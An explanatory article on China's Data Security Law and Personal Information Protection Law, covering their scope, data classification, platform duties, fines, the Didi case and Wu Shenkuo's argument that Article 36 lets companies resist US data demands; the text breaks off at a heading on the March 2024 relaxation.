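# Wu Shenkuo on China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law

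## Who is Wu Shenkuo, and which two laws does he comment on?

Wu Shenkuo (吴沈括) is a Chinese scholar of internet law at Beijing Normal University. He comments publicly on two laws that China's legislature passed in the summer of 2021. The Data Security Law covers all kinds of recorded information, and the Personal Information Protection Law covers information about identifiable people. Together with the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, they form the basis of Chinese data regulation. They apply to companies and public bodies inside China and, in some cases, to organisations abroad.

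### Wu's posts and the record of his views

Two documents connect Wu by name with these laws. The first, Caixin's news report *China’s Tighter Tech Laws Could Stymie U.S. Demands for Data Handover* (2021), identifies him as executive director of Beijing Normal University's international center for cyberspace law. It covers an online seminar on 17 September 2021, where Wu discussed how Chinese companies listed in New York might resist American demands for their data.

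The second is the International Center for the Rule of Law on the Internet's *Personal Information Protection Law* (2021), an English translation of one of the two laws, hosted on a law firm's website. The credit line names Wu and Tang Lin, a doctoral candidate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It lists Wu as executive director of the center, which is probably the institute Caixin mentioned, under another English name. It also lists him as a "doctoral director" (presumably a supervisor of doctoral students) and deputy director of the research center of the Internet Society of China, a national association for the internet industry. The credit line is undated, so it's hard to say when he took up any of these posts.

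None of this gives Wu any power over how the laws apply. Regulators write the detailed rules, investigate and impose fines, and courts hear the lawsuits. Officials and judges may find a professor's reading persuasive, but they are free to ignore it. He could have influence in less direct ways. Under the Data Security Law, the state supports universities and research institutes that help write data standards (Article 17), and industry associations draft codes of conduct for their members (Article 10). Wu's posts would suit him to either kind of work, but neither document mentions him doing it or holding a position at a regulator. His remarks are best taken as informed commentary, though they may include information that the statutes can't provide, since he told the seminar that large listed companies had talked to his side about their dealings with American regulators.

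Caixin quotes only three short passages from Wu, and the reporter, Ding Yi, paraphrases the rest of his argument. Wu probably spoke in Chinese, in which case even the quotations are translations. The article also includes background on the new laws that Ding Yi does not attribute to Wu, and it would be a mistake to treat that as Wu's opinion.

The translation credited partly to Wu is the statute in English, with no commentary. Translating Chinese legal terms involves some interpretation, but the word choices here reveal little about Wu's views because the translation is uneven. The Chinese law uses one term, 单独同意, for consent that a person gives specifically for one use of their information. The translation calls this "separate consent" in Article 14. In Article 29, on sensitive information, it uses "individual consent", which sounds like ordinary consent from an individual. Article 25 bans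 handlers from disclosing the personal information they hold, and the Chinese text allows one exception, for separate consent. The translation adds another, for disclosures that other laws require, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. These look like slips, and because the credit line has two names, it is unclear who made them.

No article or book by Wu interpreting either law has turned up, although he may well have published some in Chinese. The only evidence found of his opinions on the laws is one journalist's account of one seminar.

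### What the two laws are for

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, passed the Data Security Law on 10 June 2021. The law took effect on 1 September, according to the official text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021). In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), a full English version from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Article 1 lists the law's aims, including keeping data secure, promoting the development and use of data, protecting the lawful rights of people and organisations, and safeguarding national sovereignty and security.

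Some of these aims conflict, because restricting access to data makes them more secure but less useful. *The Making of Data Security Law in China* (Ding, 2024) treats the balance between security and development as a central problem for the law, along with how far state power may legitimately reach into data governance. Article 13 of the statute largely sidesteps the conflict by stating that development is to promote security and security is to guarantee development. Other provisions give security the stronger tools. Article 24, for instance, sets up national security reviews of data handling and makes their decisions final. *China's 2021 Data Security Law* (Kokas, 2021) interprets the whole law as a strategy for tighter oversight at home and more influence abroad. That reading fits the security chapters well, but it fits less well with the chapter that promises a market for trading data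 and support for commercial innovation.

The Personal Information Protection Law followed on 20 August 2021 and took effect on 1 November. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), Article 1 gives the law's purposes as the protection of people's rights in their personal information and the "rational use" of that information. The law mentions national security later, but not in this statement of purpose. When the law passed, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that the Data Security Law works at the macro level, while the Personal Information Protection Law is more about the individual.

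Zhou Hanhua, a legal scholar who took part in an earlier attempt at a personal information law, traces China's effort to write such a law back to 2001 in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History*. That year, the government set up a top-level group on information technology under the premier, Zhu Rongji. Twenty years later, people who wanted to sue over misuse of their information still had to rely on scattered clauses. Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, did so in what CGTN (2021), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, called China's first lawsuit over facial recognition. The court ordered a park to delete the facial data it had gathered. Guo told the channel that even he had found the case difficult to file, because the relevant rights lay in several statutes, including the consumer rights law.

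### How they fit with the Cybersecurity Law

For a few years the Cybersecurity Law did part of this job. In early 2019, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a national standard on personal information still described it as the most authoritative law protecting such information. But the law is mainly about networks. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology compares the three laws in a slide presentation, Hong (2023), titled *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* ("New developments in data security and personal information protection on the mainland"). The Cybersecurity Law defines cybersecurity as guarding networks against attack, intrusion, illegal use and accidents, so that they run reliably and the data on them stay complete, confidential and available. Under the Data Security Law's definition of data security, data must be effectively protected and lawfully used, and whoever holds them must have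 the capacity to keep them that way.

Lawful use is the important addition, because a company with a fully secure network can still break the newer law by using the data on it illegally.

The Cybersecurity Law remains in force alongside the two newer laws. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has translated the 2025 version, in which Article 6 still concerns threats to networks and attacks on critical infrastructure. SESEC's *Personal Information Protection Law* (2021), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, described the personal information law as completing a "trifecta" with the other two.

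### Whom and what they cover

The Data Security Law has a wide scope. Article 3 defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", so the law covers paper files as well as databases. Handling data includes collecting, storing, using, processing, transmitting, providing and disclosing it. A separate law also covers state secrets, and the Central Military Commission writes the rules for military data.

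The Personal Information Protection Law has a narrower scope than the Data Security Law. Article 4 defines personal information as any recorded information related to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name and phone number, as well as a customer number if somebody can trace it back to the customer. The law excludes anonymised information and exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs, such as by keeping an address book at home.

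Under Article 73 of the Personal Information Protection Law, information is anonymised only if it cannot be used to identify a person and nobody can reverse the process. The article distinguishes this from de-identification, which hides a person's identity only from those without additional information, such as a key that matches codes to names. De-identified records are therefore still personal information, and a company that only replaces names with codes must still comply with the law.

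Both laws apply beyond China's borders, but under different conditions. Under the Data Security Law, handling data abroad creates liability when it harms China's national security, the public interest, or the rights of Chinese citizens or organisations. The Personal Information Protection Law applies, even without harm, to handlers abroad that aim to offer products or services to people in China or that analyse or assess those people's activities. A foreign online shop with customers in Shanghai has duties under this law from the first order, including setting up an office or appointing a representative in China.

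*Data handler* is the usual English term for whoever has duties under these laws. The Data Security Law uses the term without defining it, but the Personal Information Protection Law defines a personal information handler as an organisation or person that independently decides the purposes and methods of handling. If a shop hires a cloud company to store its customer records on the shop's instructions, the shop is the handler. The cloud company is an "entrusted person" with lighter duties. It must keep to the agreement, protect the records and help the shop comply.

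Wu's translation uses "processor" for the same Chinese term, which can mislead readers who know European law. In the EU's data protection regulation, a processor is the party that acts on instructions, so the cloud company would be the processor and the shop would be the "controller".

The law sets stricter rules for *sensitive personal information*, which is information whose leak or illegal use could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Article 28 lists biometric data, religious beliefs, medical and financial information, a person's movements, and any information about a child under 14 as examples. A handler may use such information only for a specific purpose, where there is a real need, and under strict protection. It must tell people why it needs the information and how the use will affect them, and assess the impact beforehand. Article 29 also requires separate consent,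 a requirement that the translation with Wu's name on it makes unclear.

### The regulator in the middle

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates enforcement under both laws. Both statutes refer to it as "the national cybersecurity and informatization department" rather than by name, which DigiChina explains is a standard way of referring to the CAC.

Its position is stronger under the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 60 puts it in charge of overall planning and coordination, and Article 62 has it coordinate the writing of detailed rules, including special rules for facial recognition and artificial intelligence. It also runs the security assessments that some transfers of personal information abroad must pass.

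Under the Data Security Law, the CAC shares oversight with more bodies. It coordinates the security of *network* data, while ministries supervise their own sectors and the police and state security authorities have their own responsibilities. Article 5 places a "central leading institution for national security" above them all to set strategy and coordinate the major questions. In *开启数据安全治理新篇章* ("Opening a new chapter in data security governance"), a law firm's commentary, Duan, Cai and Hu (2021) identify this body as the Central National Security Commission and note that the legislature strengthened its role only in the final version of the law.

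The law leaves regions and industrial sectors to work out their own measures, so friction between the many authorities involved seems likely. Kokas warned a few months after the law passed that this arrangement could make agencies compete with one another. A company may then face several authorities that disagree about what it should do. Much of the detail also depends on the sector, which is a reason for caution with any general statement about what the law requires, including Wu's.

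### A hospital and a power company

The two laws can apply to the same data. Suppose a hospital keeps a file on each patient, with a name, a diagnosis and some scans. The Data Security Law applies because the file is a record of information, so the hospital must have a security system that covers the whole life of the data, train its staff and watch for risks. The Personal Information Protection Law also applies because the file relates to an identifiable person, and its stricter rules for sensitive information apply because the file contains medical information. Article 53 of the Data Security Law requires anyone handling personal information to comply with the other laws on it as well.

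If the files leak, the Data Security Law requires the hospital to act immediately, tell users promptly and report to the authorities. The Personal Information Protection Law also requires immediate action, and the notice must include which information leaked, why, what harm could follow and what patients can do about it. Under that law, the hospital may skip telling patients if it has effectively prevented the harm, unless the regulator disagrees. A hospital that causes a large leak by failing in its general security duties risks a fine of up to 2 million yuan under the Data Security Law. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the fine for a grave violation can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue.

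If the hospital removes the names for a research project but keeps a list that links codes to patients, the files are only de-identified, so the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law both still apply. If it truly anonymises the files, only the Data Security Law still applies.

A power company's records of voltages, loads and faults on its high-voltage lines concern no identifiable person, so only the Data Security Law, of the two laws, applies to them. An attacker could use these records to plan a blackout, and the law has stricter classes for data whose misuse would endanger the country. Once the company links household meter readings to a customer's account, the readings can show when somebody is at home, and both laws apply.

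## How do the laws classify data and bind platforms, and how does Wu read these duties?

The Data Security Law classifies data by the harm its misuse could do, and handlers of the higher classes have extra duties. The Personal Information Protection Law adds duties for automated decisions and for large internet platforms. I have found no statement by Wu on data classification, platform duties or the 2022 fine on the ride-hailing company Didi, although the seminar that Caixin covered took place while the regulator was reviewing Didi.

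### How Article 21 sorts data

Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law, the state protects data by category and grade. In DigiChina's translation, protection depends on how important the data are to economic and social development, and on how much danger there would be to national security, the public interest, or the rights of people and organisations if the data were altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used.

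Because the test concerns consequences, it matters little who owns the data or whether anyone has marked them secret. Handlers also have to consider risks other than leaks. If somebody altered a power company's records, for instance, engineers might switch off the wrong line. Quantity can matter too. One driver's trips reveal very little, but the trips of everyone who drives to a military base could show how many people work there and when their shifts change.

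The article also covers *important data*, which the law never defines. Instead, ministries draw up catalogues of important data through a national coordination mechanism, which the central security leadership sets up under Article 5. Each region and department then sets a specific catalogue for its own area or industry and gives the listed data special protection. A carmaker in Shanghai may therefore have to check one catalogue for cars and another for Shanghai.

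*Core data* are data related to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. The law subjects them to a "stricter management system" but does not describe it. Han Kun (2021), a Chinese law firm, notes that this class first appeared in the final draft, so comments on the earlier drafts could not address it. It is hard to tell from Article 21 alone how to separate important data from core data, since both involve national security and the public interest.

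Rules for the car industry, in force since October 2021, give a better idea of what important data are in practice. As Kokas sets out, the list includes:

- location data and the movements of people and vehicles in sensitive areas, such as military zones and government offices at county level or above
- traffic and logistics data that reflect economic activity
- operating data from charging networks
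- video from outside the car, including faces and number plates
- personal information about more than 100,000 people.

Regulators can add to the list. The last item is an example of how the classes in the two laws overlap. A customer file that counts only as personal information at a small dealership can count as important data at a large manufacturer, which must then meet the heavier duties of both laws.

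### What handlers of important data must do

All data handlers have the basic security duties described earlier for the hospital. Those that handle data online must build on the Multi-Level Protection System, an existing cybersecurity scheme that grades computer systems by the protection they need. A company may therefore grade its systems and its data separately.

Article 27 also requires handlers of important data to name the people responsible for data security and set up a management body for it. Article 30 requires them to assess their risks periodically and send the reports to the authorities. Each report must cover the types and amounts of important data, how the company handles the data, the risks, and the measures against them. The law does not specify how often to carry out these assessments and leaves that to other rules.

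The reports could help the state do more than keep individual companies safe, because regulators can use them to see who holds important data and how much.

### Is "important data" too vague?

A company needs to know whether its data are important to know whether it has these extra duties. The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 220 companies, pointed out in its *Comments on the Draft Data Security Law* (2020) that the draft did not define important data and gave too little detail on who could decide what the term covered, or by what standard. The council expected provinces to produce different catalogues with different compliance requirements, which could obstruct the data flows that companies need every day. It also asked how the catalogues would treat types of data that many industries share.

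As a remedy, it proposed to centralise the power to define important data and to draw up the lists by industry. It also recommended the definition in an earlier draft regulation, which excluded most company data.

The final law addressed only part of this objection. It gave the national coordination mechanism a role in drawing up the catalogues, but it kept the regional catalogues and still did not define the term. Kokas, writing after the law took effect, expected uneven results because wealthy and technically skilled sectors such as the car industry can write standards early, while others lack the money or expertise. Kokas also cites Huang Daoli and Hu Wenhua, of a research institute under China's Ministry of Public Security, who criticised a draft for being unclear about how agencies would deal with data security issues among themselves.

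The main reply is that regions and ministries have national guidance. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* argued that local authorities "would not be on their own", because Zuo Xiaodong, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, was leading work on a national standard. But it also noted that a 2017 guideline had already listed 27 categories of important data, which practitioners and scholars still found vague.

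According to Linklaters' *China*, a law firm's briefing, the national committee for cybersecurity standards released a national standard for classifying data in March 2024, to take effect that October. By then the Data Security Law had been in force for three years. The standard sorts data into core, important and general classes and includes rules for identifying important data.

It is less clear whether the standard has stopped the catalogues from diverging. Bird, Li and Xu (2024), in *Divergent approaches to the categorisation of ‘important data’ in China*, found that the industry ministry, the Lingang area of Shanghai and the city of Tianjin had each taken a different approach. They wrote in June, after the standard's release but before it took effect, so their findings can't show whether it has since narrowed the differences. In November, the consultancy KPMG's *数据安全：护航数字经济高质量发展* (2024)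 ("Data security: safeguarding the high-quality development of the digital economy") still described identifying important data as work in progress.

Part of the difficulty is applying the criteria. An anonymous professor who advises Beijing on data security told Dannie Peng of the South China Morning Post that China had always relied on manual judgment to separate important data from general data, and that machines would gradually take over the task. Software might make the sorting more consistent, but it would still need clear criteria. A Beijing privacy lawyer told Peng that the main challenge was making the standards "scientific and rational".

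Some scholars defend the category of important data. Liu Jinrui, of a research institute of the China Law Society, argues in *数据安全范式革新及其立法展开* ("A new paradigm for data security and its development in legislation") that it should be at the centre of data security law. Liu thinks keeping data confidential, intact and available is no longer enough, because moving, combining and analysing data on a large scale creates new dangers. The law must therefore also ensure that data use is controllable and legitimate. This is a good reason to have a special class of data, but Liu also wanted legislation to set out how to identify important data. The business council complained about much the same gap.

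The Jamestown Foundation's *China’s “Important Data” Regime Challenges Global Norms* raises a more basic objection, which no definition of "important data" could resolve. Other governments have generally declined to require protection for private parties' data that are neither classified nor personal. China defines its category only by the possible harm, without the usual distinction between public and private data.

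On this evidence, the business council was right to expect conflicting catalogues, at least up to mid-2024. Its complaint about the missing definition is weaker now that a national standard exists. A separate 2024 rule also specifies when exporters must treat data as important.

### What platforms owe their users

In June 2026, the state newspaper Guangming Daily opened *个人信息保护向精细化治理深化* (2026) ("Personal information protection moves towards finer-grained governance") with a familiar complaint. People search for shoes on a shopping platform, then open a social network full of shoes and wonder how information about their search got there.

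If the shopping platform passed on the search, the Personal Information Protection Law required it to tell the user who would receive the information and why, and to get separate consent. Article 24 covers the recommendations. In DigiChina's translation, a company that uses automated decisions to push information or advertising to people must also offer them either an option that does not target their characteristics or a convenient way to refuse.

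The law defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse or assess people's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit, and then making a decision. The process must be transparent and the result fair. Article 24 also bans "unreasonable differential treatment" in prices and other trading conditions. A travel app would probably break this rule if it charged a loyal customer more for the same hotel room because her history showed that she never compared prices. A discount for new customers is harder to judge, because the law does not define "unreasonable".

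When a decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, as the refusal of a loan might, that person can also demand an explanation and refuse to let the company decide by automated means alone.

Article 55 requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it makes automated decisions with personal information, handles sensitive information, shares or discloses personal information, hires someone else to handle it, sends it abroad, or does anything else with a major influence on individuals. The company must examine whether its purpose and methods are lawful and necessary, what the risks are, and whether its safeguards match them. It must keep the report for at least three years. Unlike the risk reports on important data, these assessments do not routinely have to go to the authorities, but investigators can consult and copy a company's records.

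Article 58 adds four duties for platforms that provide important services, have very many users and run complex businesses:

1. They must build a compliance system for personal information and set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders.
2. They must write fair and open platform rules that spell out how the businesses on the platform should protect personal information.
3. They must stop serving businesses on the platform that seriously break the law in handling it.
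4. They must regularly publish reports on their protection of personal information.

The second and third duties make platforms partly responsible for policing the businesses that operate on them. If a shop on a large marketplace sells its customers' phone numbers, the marketplace may have to remove the shop. The independent body is meant to supervise the platform itself, but Article 58 does not specify who chooses the outside members or what they can do if the platform ignores them.

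The law also doesn't specify how many users count as "very many". The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, partly fill this gap. They define a large platform as one that has at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users, runs a complex business, and handles data in ways that matter to national security, the economy or people's livelihoods.

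The CAC has since proposed more detailed rules. A September 2025 draft covers how large platforms should set up the supervisory body, and a broader November 2025 draft covers their protection of personal information. No final version of either has been found, so neither draft can be assumed to be binding.

### The fines

The two laws differ greatly in what they can cost a company. The table gives the main fines in yuan.

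| Violation | Fine on the organisation | Fine on responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law: failing in the duties of Articles 27, 29 or 30 | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| The same, with a refusal to correct or serious consequences | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Data Security Law: breaking the core data rules and endangering national interests | 2 million to 10 million | Not specified |
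| Personal Information Protection Law: ordinary violation, with a refusal to correct | Up to 1 million | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Personal Information Protection Law: grave violation | Up to 50 million, or 5% of annual revenue | 100,000 to 1 million |

For an ordinary violation of the Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 lets the authorities confiscate a company's unlawful income and suspend its app immediately, but they can fine the company only if it refuses to correct the violation. In serious cases, they can also shut down the business and temporarily bar managers from senior posts. For a large platform, the greatest threat is the fine of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, since it grows with the company.

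### The Didi case

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for violating the Cybersecurity Law and both of the newer laws. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates the decision and the CAC's answers to journalists. The CAC had found 16 violations, which it summarised under eight headings:

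- illegally collecting 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums
- collecting too much information from clipboards and lists of installed apps (8.3 billion records)
- collecting too much about passengers, including 107 million facial recognition records, 153 million home and work addresses, and details of age, occupation and family
- collecting 167 million precise locations, for example while the app ran in the background
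- collecting too much about drivers' education and storing 57.8 million of their identity numbers unencrypted
- analysing where passengers meant to travel (54 billion records), where they lived and their trips out of town, without clearly telling them
- repeatedly asking ride-sharing passengers for irrelevant phone permissions
- failing to explain clearly 19 purposes for handling personal information.

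The total came to 64.7 billion records. More than four-fifths of these were analyses of where passengers meant to travel, so the total is a poor measure of how much data Didi collected or how many people were affected.

The CAC did not publicly match the violations to particular articles, but many of them closely fit the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 6 bans excessive collection, Article 17 requires a clear explanation of purposes, and Article 51 lists encryption among the security measures handlers should adopt. The size of the fine also points to this law. The top fine for endangering the country through core data is only 10 million yuan, so most of the 8 billion probably rests on the revenue-based fine in Article 66. In *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing’s rectification of tech sector*, Brussee puts the fine at over 4% of Didi's annual revenue, close to the maximum. The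 two executives each received the maximum fine.

The decision also shows how the CAC deals with corporate groups. The regulator held the parent company responsible for all 41 Didi apps, which covered several lines of business, because the parent made the major decisions and its internal rules applied throughout the group.

The case shows much less about data classification. The CAC told journalists that Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security and that the company had pretended to comply with regulators' demands, but it kept the details secret on security grounds. All the violations it published concern personal information. Outsiders cannot tell whether Didi held important or core data, or how the regulator applied Article 21.

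Brussee suspects that national security was the real motive, and the timing supports this. The CAC began its review two days after Didi's stock market debut in the United States, reportedly after the company had ignored official warnings to delay. The privacy violations were still real, but this makes Didi's case a doubtful guide to what other platforms should expect. The CAC itself called the punishment "special and different from regular administrative punishment".

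The published decision against Didi also does not separate what the company did before the Personal Information Protection Law took effect from what it did afterwards. The CAC traced the violations back to June 2015 and treated them as continuing for seven years, but the law had been in force for less than nine months when the CAC announced the fine.

The CAC promised more enforcement after Didi, and regulators are still pursuing some of the same practices. In April 2026, the cyberspace, industry and police authorities began joint operations covering apps, online advertising, education, transport, health care and finance, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Their targets include excessive data collection, forced consent, unnecessary facial recognition, and companies that give users no effective way to delete their information or close their accounts. Xinhua, the state news agency,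 also spoke to a student named Li, who started getting sales calls immediately after registering on an educational platform to download exam notes and still does not know who obtained the information.

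## How does Wu read the rules on sending data abroad?

Wu argued at the September 2021 seminar that Chinese companies listed in New York can use China's data rules to resist American demands for their data. He had in mind the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data from providers under US jurisdiction wherever the data are stored. He cited the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures as counters to it. Under the Measures, Chinese agencies check whether a company's purchases, data handling or foreign listing could endanger national security.

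### Wu's two grounds for refusal

According to Caixin, Wu suggested two reasons a company could give for refusing to provide data. A company under cybersecurity review in China could say it has lost its right to transfer data overseas. A company could also say it is technically unable to provide the data. Wu based the second reason on the practice of some companies he knows, but did not explain why they were unable to.

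He also said that some big listed companies had felt "less pressure from U.S. regulators" since the two laws passed. This is the only evidence he gave that the defence works, and it is thin, because American regulators had hardly had time to test a refusal based on either law. When he spoke, the Data Security Law had been in force for just over two weeks, and the Personal Information Protection Law would not take effect for another six weeks.

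Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law best support Wu's argument, though Caixin does not connect it to particular articles.

### The bar on handing data to foreign authorities

Under Article 36, when foreign courts or law enforcement bodies request data, Chinese authorities handle the requests according to treaties or the principle of equality and reciprocity. In DigiChina's translation, organisations and individuals in China "must not provide" these bodies with data stored on the mainland unless the Chinese authorities approve. Article 41, in the translation credited to Wu and Tang Lin, sets the same rule for personal information.

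Suppose the FBI asks a Chinese cloud company for a customer's emails, stored on a server in Hangzhou. The company has to ask the Chinese authorities for approval or refer the FBI to them. If the authorities refuse or never reply, the company would break Chinese law by handing over the emails.

Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, lists Article 36 under blocking statutes, laws that forbid complying with foreign legal demands. Jones Day warned in *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) that Article 36 might also cover evidence that private parties abroad want for civil disputes.

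Article 48 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, official English text) sets the penalties for handing over data without approval. A company risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine is 1 million to 5 million yuan, and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licence. The individuals responsible risk fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 in serious cases. If the data are personal, the much larger fines in the Personal Information Protection Law could also apply.

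### Which demands does the CLOUD Act cover?

The CLOUD Act is a poor match for the situation Wu described. It amended an older law on stored communications and applies to companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services, such as email and cloud storage. The act covers any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", but investigators still need a warrant, court order or subpoena.

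A company does not become such a provider by selling shares in New York. A Chinese cloud company with American customers could face a demand under the act even if it isn't listed anywhere, while the act would mostly not apply to a listed carmaker. Securities regulators normally use securities law to get a listed company's records.

Chinese concern about the listings also seems to have centred on securities law. Conflict of Laws' *Red Chip Enterprises' Overseas Listing* says the "real concern" over Didi was the disclosures that US securities rules might require. In an opinion piece published by the CAC, Hu Ying, of a research institute under China's industry ministry, linked the new reviews of foreign listings partly to American audit inspections, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's imposed cybersecurity review is result of US audit inspections*. Wu may have conflated the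 two kinds of demand, or the journalist may have done so when paraphrasing.

The mismatch does not defeat his argument, because Article 36 depends on who asks for the data, not which American law they invoke. But it is unclear whether a securities regulator counts as a law enforcement body. Article 177 of China's Securities Law fits a regulator's request better, because it bars people from giving documents on securities business to anyone overseas without official approval. Caixin does not report Wu mentioning Article 177.

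The CLOUD Act also lets a provider challenge some demands that conflict with foreign law, but only if the foreign government has a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one, but China doesn't, so a Chinese provider must ask an American judge to use discretion to respect Chinese law.

### How American courts treat foreign bans

The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1987. People injured in a plane crash in Iowa had sued two French state-owned manufacturers, which cited a French blocking statute when the plaintiffs wanted documents. The court held that such a statute does not stop an American judge from ordering a company to produce evidence, even if producing it breaks the foreign law. The judge should instead weigh:

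- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm American interests, and compliance the other country's.

Some of these factors would help a Chinese company. Its data probably originated in China, and Article 36 is good evidence that Beijing sees an important interest at stake. The article also describes another way to seek the data, through the Chinese authorities, although American judges ask whether it works in practice.

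In 2019 three Chinese banks lost on this point. American prosecutors wanted records about a company suspected of helping to finance North Korea's weapons programme, and the banks replied that Chinese law required the request to go through the two countries' legal assistance treaty. The trial judge doubted that this would produce the records, held the banks in contempt and fined each of them $50,000 a day. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the contempt orders. At that rate, a bank would owe more after three weeks than the maximum corporate fine in Article 48, so breaking the Chinese law would seem to cost less than defying the American court. But the threat to a company's Chinese licence may deter it more than the fine.

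The newer laws have not fared much better. In the software dispute *Cadence v. Syntronic*, a federal court in California ordered a Beijing company in 2022 to send its computers to the United States for inspection. The company had cited the Personal Information Protection Law, but the court read that law's exception for legal obligations, in Article 13, to include obligations under foreign law. A Chinese court might well disagree, but that would not protect the company's American assets.

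On this record, Wu's defence can delay or help narrow a demand, but a company that does substantial business in the United States can't rely on it to defeat one.

### Reviews and technical obstacles

Wu's point about cybersecurity reviews has another weakness. The July 2021 revision of the Measures was only a draft, as Chow (2021) shows in *Cybersecurity Review Revised to Address Data Security of Overseas Listings*, although Caixin described it as already made. The final version took effect on 15 February 2022, according to China Briefing's *A Close Reading of China's New Cybersecurity Review Measures*. When Wu spoke, an older version was in force, and the CAC had already begun reviewing Didi and other companies.

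Goodwin's *China Issues Revised Measures* (2022) gives three situations in which a company must apply for review under the final version. An operator of critical infrastructure must apply if it wants to buy network products that may affect national security. An online platform must apply if its data handling may affect national security. A platform with personal information on more than 1 million users must also apply before it lists abroad.

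That last review happens before a company lists, so it offers little to the companies Wu was discussing, which already trade in New York. Officials can still review a listed company on security grounds, as they did with Didi. During the review, they can require the company to limit risks, which could include stopping data exports, but the Measures don't automatically ban transfers. Any protection would also end with the review.

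Technical inability is harder to judge without knowing what Wu meant by it. A provider that has no key to its customers' encrypted messages cannot produce readable text, and the CLOUD Act does not oblige it to build a way to decrypt them. But if a company's American office cannot open a database that its Chinese office can, a court may well decide that the company controls the data anyway, particularly if it arranged its systems that way to avoid such demands.

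### What happened with the audit inspections

The audit dispute gives some idea of how far China would hold its position. Under a 2020 US law, Chinese companies faced removal from US exchanges if American inspectors could not examine their auditors' work for three years in a row. China had long refused full access. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the US audit oversight board said it had obtained complete access for the first time.

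The board chose which firms and audits to inspect and could see the papers unredacted. Chinese regulators passed the papers on and took part in the interviews. This partly supports Wu, since the papers went through Chinese authorities, much as Article 36 provides. But the Americans got the access they wanted once the listings were at stake. The power to approve transfers gave Beijing leverage in the negotiations rather than giving each company its own defence. The agreement also covered only auditors' papers, so it is weak evidence about demands for user data.

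### The security assessment of 2022

Article 36 protects only data stored in China. Once a company has lawfully copied its customer records to a server in Virginia, American investigators can seek that copy. The export rules therefore help determine how much data Wu's defence could cover.

Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law offers three main routes for sending personal information abroad. A company can pass a security assessment by the CAC, get a certificate from a specialist body, or sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient. Under Article 39, it must also tell people who the recipient of their information is and get their separate consent. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, and companies that handle more than a set amount of personal information must store it in China and normally pass the assessment before exporting any.

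The CAC set out the details in *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022) ("Measures for the security assessment of data exports"), in force since September 2022. In answers to journalists, it explained that data also count as exported when they stay on a Chinese server but somebody abroad can open them. Under the original thresholds, an assessment was compulsory for:

- anyone exporting important data
- critical infrastructure operators, and handlers with information on more than 1 million people, exporting any personal information
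- handlers that had exported the personal information of 100,000 people, or the sensitive information of 10,000, since 1 January of the previous year.

The company first assesses the risks itself. It must examine whether the export is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data are, what could go wrong, and whether the recipient can protect the data. It then sends its report and the draft contract to the provincial cyberspace office, which has five working days to check that the file is complete. The CAC has up to seven more working days to accept the case and 45 to decide it, or longer if the case is complicated. A company that fails can ask for a second review within 15 working days, but that result is final.

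The CAC examines much the same matters, along with the data laws and security conditions in the recipient's country, so it can consider a law like the CLOUD Act before the data leave. The contract must also set out what the recipient will do if legal changes in its country make the data hard to protect. For data that Beijing really wants to keep from American investigators, refusing the export is probably safer than Wu's method, which starts only after a demand arrives.

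A company that exports important data in breach of these rules can be fined up to 10 million yuan in serious cases, under Article 46 of the Data Security Law. That is twice the maximum fine under Article 48 for handing data to a foreign court or police force.

### Were the first thresholds too low?

The US-China Business Council, commenting on the draft in November 2021 for 260 member companies, argued that the number of people involved is a poor measure of risk and that low thresholds would overwhelm the regulator with applications. It wanted the CAC to assess only important data. It also asked over what period companies should count people, and whether showing data on screen in an international video call was an export.

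The final Measures gave companies a counting period and a second review but kept the draft's numerical thresholds. They also dropped the draft's usual limit of 60 working days for complicated cases, which was worse for companies. The council had asked for at least 18 months to adapt, but companies got six months for exports already under way.

Early experience supports the complaint. Sha (2024), in *An Analysis of the "Adequate Protection Principle"*, cites a survey from early 2023 in which 33% of companies were unsure whether they had to apply. Sha counted only 15 approvals in roughly the system's first year. The count relies on public announcements, so the true number may have been higher. Sha also found that the CAC had published no reasoning on whether any recipient country protected data well enough. Sha proposed a list of approved countries, like the EU's.

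### The relaxation of March 2024

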